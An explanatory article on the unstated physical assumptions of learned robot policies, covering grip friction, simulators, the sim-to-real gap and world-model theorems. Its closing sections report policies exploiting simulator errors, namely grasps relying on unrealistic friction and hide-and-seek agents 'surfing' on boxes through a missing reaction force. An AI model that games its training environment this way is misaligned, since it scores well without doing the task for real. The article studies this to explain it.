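# Invalid Physical Assumptions in Learned Robot Policies

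## Learned robot policies and the physics they depend on

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For a long time, engineers wrote these functions by hand, each for one machine and one task. A learned policy is instead produced by training, either on recorded examples or through trial and error, and may be a neural network with billions of parameters. Whether its actions succeed still depends on ordinary mechanics, such as how heavy an object is, how slippery it is and how firmly it stands, and the policy can rely on these facts even if they are not written explicitly anywhere in it.

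In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) raised the mass of a simulated milk carton from 31.7 g to 308.9 g and added the word "full" to the robot's instruction. Across this and twelve similar tasks, most of the policies commanded the same lift for the heavier object as for the lighter one, within the variation between repeated runs. Often this does no harm, because the arm is strong and the grip has force to spare. Whether it does harm depends on the carton and the gripper, but the policy issues the same commands either way.

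### Observations, actions and action chunks

An observation is what the policy receives at one moment, usually one or more camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's joints. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the observation from the state, which is the complete configuration of the robot and its surroundings. A transition function maps the current state and the robot's action to the next state. Mass and friction affect this transition but may not show in the observation. For example, filling an opaque carton doesn't change the camera image, so information about the extra weight can reach the policy only through the instruction or through the arm's motion once the lift has begun.

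An action is the command that the policy sends to the robot. In LIBERO, the simulated benchmark of household tasks that the carton comes from, an action is seven numbers that specify the movement and rotation of the hand and the opening of the gripper. None of these numbers is a force. A lower-level controller converts the commanded motion into motor torques. According to *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), the controller also drives the gripper's fingers toward a target opening, which produces a squeezing force when an object blocks them.

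Most current policies compute an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot executes before the policy uses a new observation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) helped establish this method, using chunks of a fixed length k. Every k steps, the policy receives an observation and generates the next k actions, which the robot executes in order. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies now use some form of chunking, though many execute only the first part of each chunk. Three of the policies in Xu's experiment plan and execute chunks of 50 steps. At twenty commands a second, such a chunk lasts two and a half seconds. If the carton starts to slip early in the chunk, the policy cannot change its commands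 until the chunk ends.

There are good reasons to accept this delay. Chunking reduces the small imitation errors that accumulate when a policy acts on the results of its own earlier actions. Lazzati and colleagues also compared ordinary chunking with a policy that computes a new action at every step, using an observation several steps old. Across 90 LIBERO tasks, the delayed policy performed as well as the chunked one or better. Old observations evidently did little harm in these tasks. They probably do more harm when an object behaves differently from those in the demonstrations, because the robot then has something to react to.

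### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

In imitation learning, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the robot sensed and what the person made it do. The usual training method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the recorded observations. It does this by maximising the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a. That sum has no explicit terms for friction or mass. If the demonstrators always closed the gripper firmly enough for the cups in their laboratory, the policy reproduces that closure, so its actions implicitly depend on those cups' coefficient of friction.

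Reinforcement learning trains a policy from a reward instead of an example. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write that total as the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so most of this training takes place in simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise in parallel. A policy that drops a mug earns less reward, so physics does affect what the policy learns, but whether the mug slips depends on the simulator's friction, which may differ from a real mug's.

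A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate images to text from very large collections of both. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) traces the design through several well-known systems. RT-2 represents robot actions as text tokens, so the network produces a movement much as it produces a sentence. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, was trained on roughly 970,000 real-robot demonstrations. In π₀, a separate component generates a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps. Pretraining lets such a policy recognise a carton and process the word "full", but the policy has to learn from robot data how hard to grip the carton.

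### What a physics simulator computes

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two layers of a robot simulator the physics engine and the simulation platform. The engine calculates motion in short time steps. The platform supplies scenes, rendered camera images and robot models.

DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, part of the open-source engine's documentation, describes one such step. The engine computes each body's acceleration from the forces on it and uses the accelerations to update the velocities. It then corrects the velocities with contact impulses, so that solid objects do not pass through one another, and moves everything to its new position. The length of the step matters because a controller that is stable with steps of a thousandth of a second may become unstable with steps of a sixtieth, and with long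 steps a fast object can jump through a wall between one position and the next.

MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO, works from the equation of motion

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

in which M holds the masses and their distribution, v̇ the accelerations, c the effects of gravity and rotation, τ the applied forces, including those of the motors, and Jᵀf the forces from contacts and other constraints. Everything except f follows fairly directly from the positions, velocities and motor commands. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter calls finding f "the hard part": the engine has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, subject to a limit on the friction at each contact. The masses and friction coefficients in these calculations are numbers that a person, or a default setting, put into the model beforehand. If one of them is wrong, the simulation runs just as smoothly, and a policy can learn to rely on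 the wrong value.

### Friction, weight and balance

Coulomb's law is the standard approximation for friction between dry surfaces. If two surfaces press together with force N, friction can resist sliding with any force up to μN. The friction coefficient μ depends on the two materials and on whatever lies between them, so a film of water or oil can change it a great deal. A mug on a level table experiences no friction until something pushes it sideways. Friction then exactly cancels the push, until the push exceeds μN and the mug slides. The coefficient is usually somewhat lower during sliding, which is why an object that has begun to slip tends to keep slipping.

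Mass measures how strongly an object resists acceleration. Weight is the force of gravity on the object, equal to its mass m times the gravitational acceleration g, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A 0.3 kg mug therefore weighs about 2.9 newtons (N). To lift the mug off the table with an upward acceleration a, the hand has to apply a force of m(g + a), which is more than the mug's weight.

The third quantity is static stability. An object at rest on a level surface stays upright if its centre of mass, the point at which its weight effectively acts, lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact. A box of width b with its centre of mass in the middle at height h topples when it tilts past an angle of arctan(b/(2h)). For a full carton 7 cm wide with its centre of mass 10 cm up, that is about 19 degrees.

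Whether a pushed object slides or tips depends on both friction and stability. A slow horizontal push at height z makes a carton with base width b slide once the force exceeds μmg, and tips it over once the force times z exceeds mg times b/2. The carton therefore tips before it slides if μ is greater than b/(2z). For the 7 cm carton pushed 15 cm above the table, that threshold is about 0.23. The carton slides as intended on a polished tray with a coefficient of 0.2, but the same arm movement knocks it over on a rubber mat with a coefficient of 0.6. The carton's mass affects how much force the arm needs, but not whether the carton slides or tips first.

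### A worked example: squeezing a mug

A two-finger gripper that holds a mug by its sides relies on friction to carry the weight. Each finger presses with a force N, each contact can carry up to μN, and the mug stays in place if

2μN ≥ mg.

Each finger has to press on the 300 g mug with at least 2.9 N if the friction coefficient is 0.5. If the coefficient falls to 0.25, perhaps because the mug is wet, the minimum force doubles to 5.9 N.

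Suppose a policy always squeezes with 4 N. That is about a third more force than the dry mug needs, but too little to hold the wet one. By the inequality, this squeeze holds the mug only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.37. At a coefficient of 0.5, it holds objects up to about 408 g, so the mug falls after somebody pours in 250 g of coffee. The fixed squeeze thus depends on an assumption about friction and mass that neither the programmer nor the people who gave the demonstrations wrote down.

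The inequality gives the minimum grip force for an object held still between flat fingers. Accelerating the dry mug upward at 2 metres per second squared raises the required force from 2.9 to 3.5 N, and a mug held away from its centre of mass may also rotate in the grip. A constant force is also an idealisation. With a simple position controller, the force grows with the distance between the target opening and the opening at which the object stops the fingers, up to the motor's limit. If the gripper is commanded to close fully, the force therefore depends on the object's width and stiffness, not on its weight.

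Such commands are common. Park and colleagues point out that training data for VLAs often reduce the gripper signal to two values, open and closed. In their simulated tests, the commands clustered near those two extremes, with much the same distribution for a walnut as for an egg. Other designs do better by using force measurements. In *GIFT* (2026), a robot hand picked up and held a cup in all 25 attempts with or without fingertip-force readings in its observations, but the median grip force was 2.55 N without them and 1.20 N with them. The policy in *Tabero* (2026) predicts a grip force directly, and a controller adjusts the fingers until the measured force matches it, though the predicted force still has to suit the object.

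### The sim-to-real gap

A policy may have to work in physical conditions different from those it learned in. For policies trained in simulation, the standard measure of the resulting loss is the sim-to-real gap, which is the policy's performance in simulation minus its performance in reality. Wong and colleagues write it as G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π), where ψ is any score for which higher is better, most often the success rate. A policy that completes 90% of its attempts in simulation and 60% on the real robot has a gap of 30 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the difference and call it the performance gap, using "reality gap" only for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

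That mismatch has a perception part and a dynamics part. The perception part is a difference in sensor data for the same state of the world, as when the simulated camera image differs from the real one in lighting, texture or noise. The dynamics part is a difference in how the simulated and real objects move from the same state under the same action, because the friction, mass, contact model or motor timing is different.

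Suppose the simulator renders the mug perfectly but gives it a friction coefficient of 0.5, while the real mug, which is wet, has a coefficient of 0.25. A policy that squeezes with 4 N then succeeds every time in simulation and fails every time in reality, and the whole gap between the two success rates comes from dynamics. A policy that squeezes with 7 N holds the mug in both settings, so its gap is zero even though the simulator's friction coefficient is still twice the real one. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the physics behind a policy is right. A policy that learned only from real demonstrations may have no simulated score, which leaves the gap undefined. Such a policy would still drop the wet mug if it had copied a 4 N squeeze from people handling dry ones.

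## What it means for a policy to assume a physical fact

A policy that always squeezes a 300 g mug with 4 N holds it only while the coefficient of friction is at least 0.37. Saying that this policy "assumes" a dry mug could mean three things. It may mean only that the squeeze fails on wet mugs, that the network encodes a value for friction that is too high, or that the policy acts as a sensible agent would if all mugs were dry. These readings agree in easy cases but disagree in harder ones, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

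### Assumption by behaviour

On the behavioural definition, a policy assumes whatever must hold for its actions to succeed. For a physical quantity such as the friction coefficient, the validity range is the set of values at which the policy's success rate stays above a chosen level, say 90%, with everything else held fixed. A parameter sweep measures this range directly by running the policy at one value after another.

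This definition doesn't depend on the policy's internals, so it applies equally to a VLA, a hand-written script and a spring clamp. Its results do depend on what the tester holds fixed. The 4 N squeeze works whenever the mass divided by the friction coefficient is at most 2N/g, or about 0.82 kg. The minimum friction coefficient is therefore 0.37 for the 300 g mug but 0.61 for a 500 g one, so a validity range for friction means little unless the mass is also given.

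The definition also does not specify a cause. A wet mug slips out of the fixed squeeze whether the network misjudged the friction or had no way to judge it.

### Assumption by representation

Under the representational definition, a policy assumes a value if the network encodes that value and the encoded value affects the policy's actions. Both conditions need testing. Researchers usually test the first with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network encodes the property, because the probe learns from labelled examples, and it can be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two.

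Researchers test whether an encoded property affects a policy's actions by altering the activations and watching what the policy does. If they shift the encoded friction from "dry" to "wet" and the grip tightens, the encoding affects the grip; if nothing changes, it doesn't. A network could easily detect the shine of a wet mug in the camera image without using it to control the gripper.

The fixed 4 N squeeze assumes nothing about friction in this sense, even though the wet mug falls. This distinction helps when repairing a policy, because a network that encodes friction incorrectly may need better sensor data, while one that doesn't encode it has to learn that friction matters.

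### Assumption by revealed belief

By the last definition, a policy assumes the dynamics that would make its choices near-optimal. Suppose a designer wants the gripper to hold every mug and to squeeze no harder than necessary. A constant 4 N is then the best choice if the highest ratio of mass to friction coefficient among the mugs is 0.82 kg, so this is the value the policy assumes. This method identifies a specific assumed value, even if that value is wrong, without access to the network.

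Inferring beliefs from behavior can also yield a belief where there is none. A classic theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage assigns beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality. A policy that acts purely at random need not have learned how the world works, yet Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may still be able to fit such beliefs to it.

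### What the choices of a capable agent reveal

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent cannot succeed at a wide enough range of goals without correct information about the world, which gives more reason to take revealed beliefs seriously. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and they showed how to calculate these estimates from the agent's choices alone.

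The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities stay constant over time, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is called the failure rate, but it measures the shortfall against the best agent, not the share of attempts that fail.

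The procedure consists of either-or choices. Let s be "mug between the fingers", let a be "lift with the standard squeeze", and let s′ be "mug in the air". The agent can satisfy its goal by making ten lifts of which at most r succeed, or ten lifts of which more than r succeed. The two options start with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing. A capable agent picks "more than r" at r = 0 and "at most r" at r = 10. It switches when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 5 if the squeeze holds the mug half the time and 8 if it holds the mug 80% of the time. Dividing the switching point by the number of lifts gives an estimate of P. An imperfect agent may pick the worse option when the two are almost equally likely to succeed, which makes the switching point less precise.

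Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate. For a transition probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the fraction is 0.5 divided by 44.1, and its square root is about 0.106. The estimate is therefore off by at most about 0.11. Depth can make up for weak performance: an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 meets the same bound at a depth of 442.

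The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that did not meet its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it requires the agent to succeed in the true environment, which a policy that misjudges friction will often fail to do. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for such cases. If an agent's choices are near-optimal under its own model, accurate or not, the same procedure returns that model. This gives the revealed-belief definition an exact method, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

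Current VLAs are also very different from the agents in the theorem. They are trained on ordinary tasks, such as putting the milk in the basket, which do little to prepare them for a request to lift a mug ten times and drop it at least four times.

### What the theorem leaves open

The bound only loosely constrains rare events. If the mug slips in one lift out of a hundred, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of 0.021, about twice the probability of a slip. The agent can therefore meet the performance requirement without distinguishing a mug that slips occasionally from one that never slips. A robot that repeats the task thousands of times would encounter such slips regularly.

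The theorem also gives nothing useful for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent, one that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A firm squeeze may be the best choice whether it holds the mug 30% or 95% of the time.

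The theorem's remaining limitation is that it assumes full observability. Mass and friction usually do not show in a camera image, so a theorem about fully observed states has little bearing on them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and choose some actions at random. The extended proof requires a failure rate below 0.5 and gives a looser bound. In this version, n is the number of trials, and a goal with n trials has depth 2n + 1. With the earlier probability and failure rate, 50 trials give an error of at most about 0.12, at a goal depth of 101.

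The extension is weaker than it sounds because Cifuentes defines the goals over the true states, including those the agent cannot see, so an agent may achieve a goal without any sign of having done so. If the goals instead concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not model the underlying world. For example, a robot policy that succeeds at goals about seeing the mug slip may have to encode how often it slips, but probably not whether weight or wetness is the cause.

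Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, attack the requirement of all-round competence. They prove that a deterministic agent whose actions depend only on the current state and goal, if it is anything short of optimal, falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals for which the best achievable success depends on that transition alone. Their bound is

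|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

which comes to about 0.044 for the worked example, less than half the earlier figure. For the slip with a probability of 0.01 it gives 0.013. That is an improvement on 0.021 but still larger than the probability in question.

In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that their method had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the pen-and-paper task. However, certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, as a reference, so certifying how a policy treats a wet mug requires first finding out how often the wet mug slips.

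### Inferring believed physics from mistakes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who control a machine badly because they misjudge how it responds. Their method assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs, and it searches for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable.

The chance that the person picks action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the future reward that the person expects from the action:

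Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here R is the reward, V(s′) summarises the value of the options available from the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E is taken over the next states the person believes will follow, which may differ from the ones that actually follow. Reddy and colleagues take the reward as known and adjust the believed dynamics until the formula fits the person's actions.

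Behavior on one task is not enough to infer the dynamics a pilot believes in. If a pilot always flies toward the same landing pad, the data fit a pilot who believes that every button leads straight to the pad. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards but the same physics, and in some experiments they also restrict the believed dynamics to resemble the real ones.

They tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using three thrusters. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The physics that the algorithm inferred from their play had a slower game speed than the real game. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where the player expected each command to take the craft and issued the command that would take it there. Players' landing success rate was significantly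 higher with this help. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The improvement is fairly good evidence that the recovered physics captured something about how the players chose, but it doesn't prove what they believed. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, a person may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too hard to calculate with.

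Researchers could in principle apply the same calculation to a robot policy, which they can query as often as they like. But behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions without optimising a reward for the task, so the policy's copying errors would appear in the results as strange beliefs about physics.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a policy always fully closes a gripper whose motor can press with at most 20 N. Park and colleagues found that many VLAs come close to this in practice. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the gripper can hold a rigid object lighter than about 2 kg, and won't break it if the object can withstand 20 N. The policy therefore assumes by behaviour that objects fall within these limits. It assumes nothing by representation, because no encoded value can change a constant command. Its revealed belief is indefinite, because full closure is a good choice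 whether objects are heavy, slippery or unbreakable.

Richens and colleagues raise a related objection to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, a result in cybernetics that treats a successful controller as a model of the system it controls. They note that the controller's policy could be a constant function, which they don't consider meaningful evidence of a model. The gripper's limits aren't evidence of a model either. They are worth measuring, but they come from the motors and objects involved, not from anything the gripper has learned.

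A reflex controller is the opposite case, because it adapts without representing anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between sensing and action. For example, a gripper could start with a light squeeze and tighten a little whenever a fingertip sensor detects slip. It would hold dry, wet and full mugs without estimating mass or friction.

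Judged by its behaviour, the reflex still assumes that the motor can supply the final force and that the fingers will tighten before the object is gone. An object in free fall drops about 1.2 cm in 50 milliseconds and 4.9 cm in 100, so with fingertips 2 cm tall, a 100-millisecond reaction may be too late. The reflex replaces a narrow assumption about friction with one about its own reaction time. Its revealed belief is best described as uncertainty, since a careful agent that did not know the friction would also start with a light grip and tighten it as needed. However, the designer supplied that caution, and the controller itself holds no beliefs.

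The third case is a robot that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre. For a solid ball of mass m and radius R on a plate tilted by θ, gravity pulls along the slope with mg sin θ and friction f acts against it:

ma = mg sin θ − f

Friction also makes the ball spin. A solid ball resists spinning with a moment of inertia of (2/5)mR². If it rolls without slipping, its angular acceleration is a/R, so

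fR = (2/5)mR² · a/R, and hence f = (2/5)ma.

Putting this into the first equation gives

a = (5/7) g sin θ.

Mass and radius cancel, so any solid ball, from a marble to a bowling ball, accelerates at about 1.22 metres per second squared at a tilt of 10 degrees. As long as the arm can carry the weight and the ball fits on the plate, a policy for this task assumes nothing about mass or radius under any of the definitions. Even if a probe could read the ball's mass from the network, there would be no reason for a change in the encoded mass to change the tilt.

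The derivation also shows that the policy assumes the ball is solid and rolls without slipping. Rolling without slipping requires a friction coefficient of at least (2/7) tan θ, or about 0.05 at 10 degrees. The factor 5/7 applies to a solid ball. For a thin hollow ball the factor is 3/5, so it accelerates 16% more slowly.

Simulation results are consistent with this analysis. In the master's thesis *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede trained policies for this task and then varied the ball's properties one at a time. Mass and radius had almost no effect on performance, but friction, rolling resistance and the position of the centre of mass all affected it. A policy trained at a rolling-friction coefficient of 0.05 worked best near that value. At higher values it left the ball short of the centre, and at lower values it could not bring the ball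 to rest.

### Choices that fit more than one explanation

A 300 g mug with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs a squeeze of 2.9 N from each finger, and so does a 150 g mug with a coefficient of 0.25. If a policy squeezes with exactly 2.9 N, we can infer that it assumes a ratio of mass to friction coefficient of 0.6 kg, but we can't infer either quantity separately. Repeating the grasp or lifting with a greater acceleration a doesn't help, because the required squeeze is m(g + a)/(2μ), which depends on the same ratio m/μ.

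To separate mass from friction, an observer needs a choice that depends on them differently, such as the arm's lifting force, which depends on mass but not on friction at the fingers. But the actions of many policies, including those in LIBERO, don't include forces. The Lunar Lander study shows a milder form of the problem. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, while the algorithm modeled them as expecting a slower game, and either would explain why they fired the thrusters too late.

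Goals cause a deeper ambiguity than physical ratios do. Suppose a policy grips the 300 g mug with 12 N, about four times the necessary force. It may have a goal that includes gentle handling but act as if the mug weighed 1.2 kg. Or it may act on the correct weight but have a goal that does not include avoiding damage. The grip alone is consistent with both explanations, but the first policy needs better information about weight, while the second needs a penalty for squeezing too hard.

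Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that either the goal or the beliefs are known, and that choice largely determines the answer. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who infers an agent's goal and beliefs jointly from its actions. It then assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment, so only the goal has to be inferred. Applied to the 12 N grip, that assumption leads to the conclusion that damage does not count in the policy's goal. Reddy and colleagues instead treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs, which leads to the conclusion that the policy assumes the object is heavy.

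Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed the general difficulty in their 2017 paper *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. Reddy and colleagues cite it to support a result from a simulated grid world. An algorithm that estimated rewards and believed dynamics at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than their method, which first learned the dynamics from tasks with known rewards.

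An agent with the right goal and accurate beliefs may also choose a poor action because it plans badly, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions. They also prove that when a policy performs badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which it performs well. A model that makes the behaviour look sensible is therefore weak evidence about what the policy has learned.

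Experimenters can test why a robot grips a cup hard in some ways that they cannot with a person. They can hand the policy a transparent, visibly empty cup. If the grip loosens, the policy was responding to apparent weight. If it stays at 12 N, the goal or a fixed habit becomes the more likely explanation. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they can also read the reward function and check whether it penalises force. Demonstrations have no reward function to check, and the demonstrators may have gripped hard because the cups were heavy or because nobody asked them to be gentle.

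### When robustness makes knowledge unnecessary

A policy's physical assumptions may seem unimportant if the policy works. A gripper that holds every mug in the kitchen doesn't need an accurate estimate of their weights, and an engineer could reasonably prefer a wide validity range to an accurate assumption.

The objection is correct whenever a single action succeeds at every value the robot will meet. Write A(θ) for the set of actions that succeed when the physical quantity has the value θ. If some action belongs to A(θ) for every θ in the range, the policy can use that action and ignore θ. Mugs between 100 and 500 g with a friction coefficient of 0.5 need a grip force between 1 and 4.9 N, and a stoneware mug can withstand far more, so a constant 10 N works for all of them. The policy still assumes, in the behavioural sense, that no mug is much heavier or more slippery than these, but it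 doesn't need the weight of a particular mug.

The condition can fail for milk cartons. Suppose an empty carton buckles at 6 N, while a full 1 kg carton, supported from inside by the milk, must be squeezed with 9.8 N to keep it from slipping. Each can be lifted safely, but no single grip force works for both, and they look the same from the outside. The policy then needs information about the contents, either from the instruction or from touch or force feedback during the lift. A slip reflex can provide it without any representation of mass, if it acts in time. A policy that executes a 2.5-second action chunk without a new observation cannot react to slip during that chunk.

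Treede's ball-on-plate policies show how this limit can affect training for robustness. The EPOpt method sampled new physical parameters for each simulated attempt. It produced cautious policies that coped well with low friction but failed to bring the ball to the centre when friction was high. The RARL method trained the policy against an opponent that pushed the ball, which made the policy more aggressive, better at high friction and worse at low friction. Both methods widened the validity range in one direction and narrowed it in another. The observations contained positions and velocities but no measure of friction, and the network had no memory from which to estimate it.

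Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Adapting to such changes is a stronger requirement than succeeding at many goals in one fixed environment. The result is consistent with the stoneware mug example, where the same squeeze is good enough everywhere and the agent doesn't need to adapt.

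How much information a policy needs therefore depends on how success is defined. In the *GIFT* experiments, fingertip-force readings did not change how often the robot hand held the cup, so the success rate alone gives no reason to include them. But they more than halved the median grip force, which would matter if the cup were thin enough to crush.

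## How wrong physical assumptions enter a policy

A policy's physical assumptions come from the simulator and reward used to train it, the demonstrations it was trained to imitate, and the pretrained network it started from. Each can introduce errors, and the repair an error needs depends on its source.

The policy that squeezes every mug with 4 N may have been trained in a simulator with a wrong value in a valid equation, such as a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the mug's real coefficient is 0.25. Or the simulator may have used a wrong law. If it applied Coulomb's law to a fingertip so soft that friction doesn't grow in proportion to the squeeze, no coefficient would make the equation correct for every squeeze. The policy may also be missing a quantity. If none of its inputs depends on the mug's weight, it couldn't adjust its grip to that weight even if the simulator were perfect.

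### Simplifications in the simulator

Simulators leave out much of real physics to run fast. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most simulators treat objects and robot parts as perfectly rigid, although real frames bend under load and real joints have some play. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque instantly, while real ones lag, and the torque available to a mobile robot drops with its battery's voltage. Mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure and can change over time, so a developer may keep a default value, such as LIBERO's uniform density.

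Contact is especially hard to calculate, and physics engines approximate it in different ways. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), MuJoCo uses soft constraints that act over a short time, while PhysX uses hard constraints and then corrects any overlap between objects. The same mug with the same friction coefficient may therefore move differently in the two engines.

*Real-IKEA* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) documents how one such simplification changes what a policy learns. Physics engines commonly detect collisions using convex shapes, which have no holes or hollows. If a developer wraps a drawer handle in a single convex shape, the gap behind the handle becomes solid, though the rendered image still shows a gap. A simulated finger can't enter it, so the policy has to pinch the handle and pull. A pinch can pull with a force of at most 2μN, the same limit as for lifting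 the mug, and it slips if the drawer resists with more force than that.

The researchers tested this limit on simulated drawers with loop-shaped handles. GraspGen, a learned model that proposes grasps, opened 96% of them at low resistance, 32% at normal resistance and 11% at high resistance. People steering the gripper remotely opened all of them at every level, because they could hook one of its fingers through the loop. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train policies, which learned to pull by friction when the collision shapes were coarse and to put a finger through the loop when the shapes were accurate, built from hundreds of small convex pieces. This last comparison is qualitative and simulated, so it is better evidence of what policies learn than of how they would perform on a real drawer.

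Idealised motors cause a similar problem for robot hands. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, ByteDance Seed (2025) trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to grip with a commanded force. The real hand had no torque sensors, its gears had play, and its motors delivered less torque at higher speeds. The team therefore measured how motor current related to torque on the real hand, and varied the simulated motors' limits during training. Without such corrections, a policy can learn to rely on torque that the real fingers can't produce.

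### Training favours the simulator's errors

Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and some behaviour scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Simulator errors therefore do more harm than they would if policies encountered them only by chance.

Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of its attempts both in simulation and in reality. Another succeeds in 95% in simulation, because it relies on friction that real fingers don't have, but in only 10% in reality. Training on simulated reward selects the second policy because the algorithm has no access to the real success rates. Training for longer doesn't help, because it gives the algorithm more chances to find such a policy.

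Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. Let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π when the physical parameters, such as mass and friction, have the values ξ. Training samples n sets of parameters and looks for the policy with the highest average reward Ĵₙ(π) over them. The bias is

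b = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where both maxima are over policies. The first term is the score that training reports on average, and the second is the best average score that any policy can really achieve. Muratore and colleagues use a standard inequality to prove that the difference is never negative, even if the sampled parameters are correct on average.

Suppose half of all mugs are wet. A light squeeze holds every dry mug and drops every wet one, so its true success rate is 0.5. A firm squeeze never drops a mug but cracks 30% of them, wet or dry, so its true success rate is 0.7. If the designer models one randomly chosen mug and it is dry, training selects the light squeeze, which scores 1.0 on that mug. If the mug is wet, training selects the firm squeeze, which scores 0.7. The average score is 0.85, but no policy can have a true success rate above 0.7, so the bias is 0.15.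 Modeling two randomly chosen mugs halves the bias to 0.075.

This proof assumes that the real parameters come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so it covers errors in parameter values but not in the simulator's equations. If the contact equations allow something that never happens in reality, it can happen with every sampled mug, and sampling more mugs doesn't reduce the error.

ByteDance Seed reports that robot-hand policies trained to pick objects up from a simulated table often learned precarious grasps, such as two-finger pinches, that depended on unrealistic friction. The team changed the task so that the hand lay palm up and caught objects dropped from above. This encouraged grasps that enclose the object and avoided the approach phase, in which policies had exploited the simulated physics.

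### Surfing on boxes and other exploits

The best-known example of a policy exploiting simulated physics comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned a reward when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see any hider. The agents got no direct reward for using objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

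After 380 million episodes, the seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. Each agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent wasn't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could hold on to it and carry it along. A person can't do this, because walking forward means pushing backward on whatever is underfoot, and on a box that backward push cancels the forward pull. The simulation left out this reaction force, so the agents relied on a wrong physical law, and adjusting the box's mass or friction would not have corrected it.

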